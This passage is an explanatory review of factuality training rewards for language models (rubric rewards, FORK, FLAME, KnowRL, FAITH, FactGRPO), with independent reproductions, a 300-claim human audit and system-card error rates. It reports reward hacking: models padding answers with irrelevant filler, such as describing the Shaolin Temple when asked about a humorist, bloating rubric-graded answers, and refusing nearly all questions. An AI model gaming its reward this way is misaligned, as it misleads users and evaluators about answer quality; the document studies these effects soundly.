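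Factual correctness may have fallen because the answers contained more claims, even if the share of false claims didn't rise. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but their error rate hardly changed. The judges are instructed to base the factual rating on the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate gets a lower rating. They are also instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, though a reader who wanted more detail could reasonably prefer the long answer.

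The effect was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. There, the same trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and its safety rating didn't fall. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact sizes of the declines are uncertain.

### Adding precision to the rubric

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the ordinary rubric reward as a form of recall and combines it with a new kind of precision. Its reward, FORK, gives credit only for sentences that are correct and necessary.

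A model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. A grader model then decides which units help to meet which rubric criteria. Every criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the units that help to meet it. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold. The grader also checks separately whether each unit is factually correct. The reward is:

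> precision = units that are both necessary and correct / all units
>
> reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score, and a larger β gives more weight to recall.

Suppose the question is what Marie Curie won her two Nobel Prizes for, and the rubric has one criterion for each prize. An answer has four units, all true:

| Unit | Criterion | Credit |
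|---|---|---|
| She won the physics prize for research on radiation. | physics | 0.5 |
| She won the chemistry prize for discovering polonium and radium. | chemistry | 1 |
| Her research on radiation earned her the physics prize. | physics | 0.5 |
| She was born in Warsaw. | none | 0 |

Recall is 1, so an ordinary rubric reward would be at its maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, FORK counts three of the four units as necessary, which gives a precision of 0.75 and a reward of 0.86. With a threshold of 0.6, neither sentence about physics counts as necessary because they share one point, and the reward drops to 0.4. With either threshold, removing the repetition and the birthplace raises the reward to 1.

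Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 graded the results, using the same rubric-free judging instructions for the win rate. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate against starting model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
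| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The ordinary rubric reward again made answers far too long. One model, asked whether allergies cause coughing, answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then repeated much the same advice several times. FORK kept most of the gain in recall, raised precision above the starting model's and shortened the answers by more than half. With β = 1.25, recall was 35.8%, about the same as with the ordinary reward, and precision was still 49.0%.

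The improvement in win rate given in the abstract, from 10.6% to 68.0%, is FORK's gain over OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The ordinary reward had a win rate of 3.1%. FORK's win rate was 74.1% on HealthBench and, at β = 1.25, 61.5% on science questions.

Adding two criteria to the rubric, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct, barely helped. Each was one yes-or-no verdict among many, so a model could fail both and still get most of the reward. How precision and recall were combined also mattered. When Ryu and colleagues averaged them instead of using F1, recall fell to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

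The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK uses precision criteria that a model writes for each question before training. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under another set, while FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. The variant's answers were nearly twice as long as FORK's, so the two sets of instructions may differ mainly in how strongly they discourage long answers. Ryu and colleagues did not report results for the ordinary rubric reward under the second set, so it is unclear whether its answers would lose as often under other instructions.

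### Who writes the list, and what it omits

Every reward in this section depends on someone's judgment of what a complete answer should include. Jhaveri's list comes from a transcript, which limits disagreement about what the patient and doctor said. The formula still gives each claim equal weight, so omitting a drug allergy lowers the reward by the same amount as omitting a minor detail of the patient's routine.

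For open questions, the rubric writer's judgement matters much more. Wang and colleagues checked their method on 75 questions and found that the merged rubrics covered the content of answers by several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6. This test is useful for finding gaps, but it would miss a fact that all the models tend to overlook. Merging also makes the list longer, and requiring points that only one writer thought necessary means an answer must contain more. This may partly explain why Qwen's answers grew from 16 claims to almost 25 under the soft combination.

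The model is not shown the list during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 of the available reward, compared with 0.25 without it. Some of that difference arises because a criterion often states the fact that the answer must include. But the difference also means that much of what a rubric requires is hard to guess from the question, so mentioning everything that might be on the list is a good way to earn more reward.

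FORK discourages that strategy but relies even more on the rubric. A useful sentence that no criterion mentions earns nothing under the ordinary reward, but under FORK it counts as unnecessary and lowers precision. For example, a warning about a rare drug interaction would reduce the reward if the writer of the rubric hadn't thought of it. Ryu and colleagues tested their necessity labels by deleting the units marked unnecessary, and found that rubric recall hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. But this test measures the loss with the same rubric, so it can't detect the removal of useful content that the rubric omits.

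Penalties for bad content are harder to write in advance than requirements for good content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. If a grader checks each sentence instead, nobody has to list the errors in advance, but the grader must be able to recognise them.

### Whether a combination can improve everything

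Several of these rewards improved both support and coverage. This was possible because the starting models left out facts that were in the transcript or that they had learned, and included claims with little basis. Training can correct both problems without a trade-off.

After that, the weights determine which improvement matters more. Under Wang's soft combination, covering one more of ten required points adds 0.4 · 0.08, or 0.032, to the reward, while an unsupported sentence can lower it by 0.5. Assume that a new sentence covers the point only if it is true, and ignore the relevance term. If the rest of the answer has a 90% chance of being fully supported, adding the sentence raises the expected reward only if its risk of error is below about 7%. If that chance is only 20%, the limit rises to about 24%, because the answer has probably already lost its grounding credit. Adding the sentence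 would never raise the expected reward if only grounding counted, but would do so at any risk of error if only the rubric counted.

The same calculation shows a weakness in combining coverage with an all-or-nothing G. Once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, further ones do not lower the reward, so a model that is likely to make one mistake has little incentive to avoid others. FORK avoids this because every incorrect unit lowers precision.

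Even FORK did not improve every quality that Ryu and colleagues measured. GPT-5.4's ratings from 1 to 7, given without the rubric, were:

| Quality | Starting model | Ordinary rubric reward | FORK, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
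| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK scored higher than the ordinary rubric reward on every quality, including completeness, so the losses under the ordinary reward were not a necessary result of fuller answers. Compared with the starting model, FORK gained in completeness and safety, lost more than a point in conciseness, and was slightly lower in correctness and relevance. GPT-5.4 rated the result better overall, but a user who wants a two-sentence answer might disagree.

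## Independent reproduction and human checks

Nearly all the results so far come from the researchers who designed the methods. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods to see whether the published gains hold, first in each method's original setting and then on one shared model. The five are FLAME, FactAlign, Xilun Chen's online method (which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO), KnowRL and FAITH. The last two train models on short questions with a known answer.

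### Two methods for short questions

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models with GRPO. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. After a wrong answer, the model can recover 1/15 of a point for each fact in its chain of thought that Wikipedia supports, up to one point. Correct formatting adds a point, and incorrect formatting subtracts one.

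Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p. Ignoring the credit for reasoning, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. As Amatya and colleagues point out, refusing therefore earns more when p is below 2/3. Even if every wrong answer recovered the full point it loses, refusing would still earn more when p is below 1/2.

On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Ren's 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model almost never reaches either threshold. Training cut its wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves about 1.7% correct both before and after, so the model replaced wrong answers with refusals without losing correct ones. On a Chinese version of the test, another model's wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 28.4%, but the published rates imply that its correct answers also fell, from about 7% to 3%.

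When Ren and colleagues deducted a point for each refusal, the DeepSeek model at first refused more often, then went back to guessing. They call this reward hacking, although under that rule a guess can never score worse than a refusal.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each training question six times. They treated the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer was correct, and as "honest" if all six answers meant the same thing. These two tests define four states. They added a description of the state to the prompt, then trained the model using PPO, with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer plus between −2 and +2 points depending on the state. A separate model can then correct the answer using Wikipedia passages.

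In the published formula, the bonus depends on the question's state, not the answer, so a refusal gets the same bonus as a guess. The supervised stage also always uses the reference answer as its target, so it is hard to see how the model would learn to refuse, even though one of Dong and colleagues' two measures gives credit for refusing unknown questions.

### What the rebuilt methods reproduced

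The table compares the main published results with those Amatya and colleagues obtained. An arrow shows the change from the starting model to the trained one.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign retrained, change in F1@100 (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL released model, SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
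| FactGRPO, biography precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO, Alpaca-Fact precision (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| FAITH, average gain from PPO (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's factuality advantage was reproduced, but it was smaller. Its biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those of a model trained with standard fine-tuning and DPO, compared with 5.6 points in the original paper. In both studies, the factuality-based DPO stage slightly lowered FActScore. FLAME still scored higher because it had a higher score after supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO lowered the other model's score more.

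Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. In their comparisons, its answers beat the standard model's only 37.7% of the time. But FLAME's developers never released their reward models, including the one meant to protect instruction-following, so Amatya's team had to substitute their own. They also used a newer judge, and can't tell which change caused the different result.

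FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one. On 190 LongFact prompts, its answers had 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the starting model's, with almost the same total number of claims. This is good evidence that training on a factuality score can make answers more accurate without shortening them, though it doesn't show whether the new claims were relevant. The retrained version used a smaller model and left out the general-purpose training data. The FactAlign paper had also reported no gain without that data.

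KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA reproduced, even though the released model answered fewer questions correctly than the starting model. The published measure excludes refusals, and training raised the refusal rate on 500 questions from 10.2% to 93.0%. The starting model answered nine of about 450 attempted questions correctly (about 2%), while the released model answered two of 35 (5.7%).

Four runs that trained KnowRL from scratch ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. These runs either skipped the initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. With the supervised stage and the paper's settings, refusals stayed near 0.2%. Both outcomes occurred with the same points for correct answers, refusals and errors, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to refuse almost every time.

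When Amatya and colleagues published their paper, only the FAITH team had replied to their questions. The team supplied the data for the correction stage, but too late to be included, and confirmed that it had lost one configuration file. The rebuilt FAITH never refused to answer on three test sets and almost never on the fourth, even though it classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown. This is consistent with a reward that gives the model no gain for refusing.

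### The five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues then applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model. In the long-form tests, they used VeriScore on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, the AlpacaEval instructions that ask for facts. A language model also judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt.

Each cell below gives the result before and after this relevance filter. Precision is in percent, and the other columns give supported claims per answer.

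| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1 → 28.3 | 12.0 → 10.6 | 61.8 → 49.1 | 19.9 → 15.9 |
| FLAME | 33.8 → 29.4 | 10.6 → 9.7 | 62.1 → 50.0 | 18.2 → 14.5 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 → 28.4 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 59.8 → 48.4 | 18.1 → 14.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 → 23.7 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 58.2 → 47.1 | 20.8 → 16.9 |
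| FactGRPO | 34.2 → 30.1 | 10.1 → 9.0 | 62.4 → 47.1 | 17.6 → 13.2 |
| FAITH | 37.4 → 37.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 10.1 → 9.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Before filtering, no trained model was significantly better than the original model. After filtering, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 1.7 points higher than the original model's. This gain was statistically significant, but it disappears if K is 23 instead of 20. The only other significant gain was in FAITH's precision on biographies.

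FAITH had the highest biography precision because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the original model. This brevity seems to come from the supervised stage, where the model imitates short reference answers. Amatya and colleagues say that FAITH's reward favours brevity, but their appendix shows that the answers were already three words long after the supervised stage and that PPO didn't shorten them further. FAITH therefore shows that precision can be very misleading, but it isn't a clear case of reward hacking.

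The supervised stage also explains FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began, and ended at 23.1%. For every method with a separate supervised stage, the next stage changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points, so the comparison mostly tests the supervised stages.

Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and predicted before testing that the gain would fall well short of the original. The average reward hardly rose during training. They rightly treat the result as showing what a tenth of the training can achieve, not whether the method works. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft also found only small gains in precision with a similar reward. Nobody outside the original group has yet reported a full-scale reproduction.

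Each method had a single training run on the shared model, so the differences between methods also include an unknown amount of chance.

### Filler before and after training

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two fifths of long answers, and report that FactGRPO's reward rises with their number.

Their examples show how large the incentive is. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers come from a first run without the relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1. Even with the full 0.1, a biography with average precision would score only about 0.44.

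However, the original model wrote filler too. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of its biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that write long answers. But on Alpaca-Fact, the filter removed more from FactGRPO's answers, averaging 4.4 supported claims per answer (25% of supported claims) compared with 4.0 (20%) for the original model.

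These runs therefore show that filler raises the reward, but not that training made filler much more common. Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with each method's reward. After adjusting for length, FLAME's answers scored lower than the original model's on FLAME's reward, and KnowRL's answers scored about the same as the original model's on KnowRL's reward, so training can't have taught either model to exploit its own reward. In Xilun Chen's full-length runs, supported claims increased while the win rate fell, which is stronger evidence that a model learns to add filler.

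### How much the scores depend on the measurement

In the table, the relevance filter also changed the scores more than most of the training did. It lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote long answers. It also moved FactGRPO from first place to joint fourth on Alpaca-Fact.

The choice of K changes the scores but hardly affects the ranking. When Amatya and colleagues varied K from 5 to 29 for an earlier set of biographies, FactGRPO stayed ahead of the original model throughout, with its F1@K falling from 0.46 to 0.35 and the original model's from 0.44 to 0.33.

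Changing the evidence matters more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. The Wikipedia articles supported two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to significantly above it, whereas a model that relied heavily on filler should have dropped relative to the original.

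How evaluators score answers that make no claims can reverse a result. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 0.101 when these answers count as zero and 0.781 when they are left out. Readers can't tell from a single precision figure which rule the evaluator used, or that FAITH produced only about one supported claim for every ten answers.

Precision on attempted short questions has a similar weakness. FLAME correctly answered 21.5% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the original model. But it declined more often, and it correctly answered slightly fewer of the questions overall (3.2%, compared with 3.4%).

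Results vary even when the same test is repeated. Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge model changed up to a third of the grades, although FactGRPO and FAITH still scored far below the others. Differences of one or two points between methods deserve little weight unless the evaluators scored the same answers together and tested the difference statistically.

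### A human check of 300 claims

Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the original model. They saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and the evidence, but not the automatic labels. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, and of supported and unsupported claims.

The annotators agreed on whether a claim was supported in 78% of the cases they both labelled. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. They confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of its rejections were wrong, at least among claims clear enough for two people to agree on.

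This could greatly change the scores. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the original model's 27.6 claims per biography, or 43%. If the audit's rates applied to all 27.6 claims, the evidence would support about 17 of them, or 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit combined biographies with other questions and included six models.

False rejections during training could push a model towards well-documented facts. The audit didn't examine whether obscure facts are wrongly rejected most often, so it doesn't show how strong this effect might be.

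The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, even though they were instructed to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt. The biographies therefore probably contain less filler than the filter counted. At the audit's 55% rate, the original model's 1.4 filler claims per biography would fall to about 0.8.

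Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In one biography, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims. In another, it twice credited the statement that a woman was a community leader, so the repetition that CORE was designed to filter out can still raise a VeriScore result.

### What developers report about deployed models

Developers rarely say whether they train deployed models on claim-level scores, but some publish error rates that readers can compare with the amount of information in the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the fullest example. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. The card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows the number of correct claims alongside the error rates:

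| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major error (%) | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

These figures imply that o3 made roughly 1.1 incorrect claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. Correct claims fell by only 6%, so brevity explains little of the improvement. The change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main looks more like a trade-off, with about 38% fewer incorrect claims and 13% fewer correct ones. Neither comparison shows whether users needed the missing claims.

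OpenAI also tested the models on LongFact questions and FActScore biographies. In these tests, the grader first lists only the claims relevant to the prompt, so filler can't lower the error rate if the grader applies the rule well. In a check of the grader used for the ChatGPT prompts, people agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI says that manual inspection of the disagreements tended to favour the grader, which found errors that people had missed. Amatya's audit, by contrast, found a problem with VeriScore, which rejected many claims that people accepted.

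The card's SimpleQA results without web access can be used to estimate abstention on short questions. o4-mini was correct 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was correct 22% of the time and wrong 26%, leaving about half the questions unanswered. Its accuracy was two points lower than o4-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points lower, a far better trade-off than that of KnowRL's released model. Accuracy alone would still rank o4-mini higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* criticises evaluations that score only accuracy, because guessing sometimes earns credit and declining to answer never does.

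Information about 2026 models is less complete. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. On a multilingual test it had the lowest rate of incorrect answers, 12.1%. These results count whole answers to short questions, so they can't reveal padding or omissions in long answers.

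Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who say that the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain its evaluations, and give OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark as an example.
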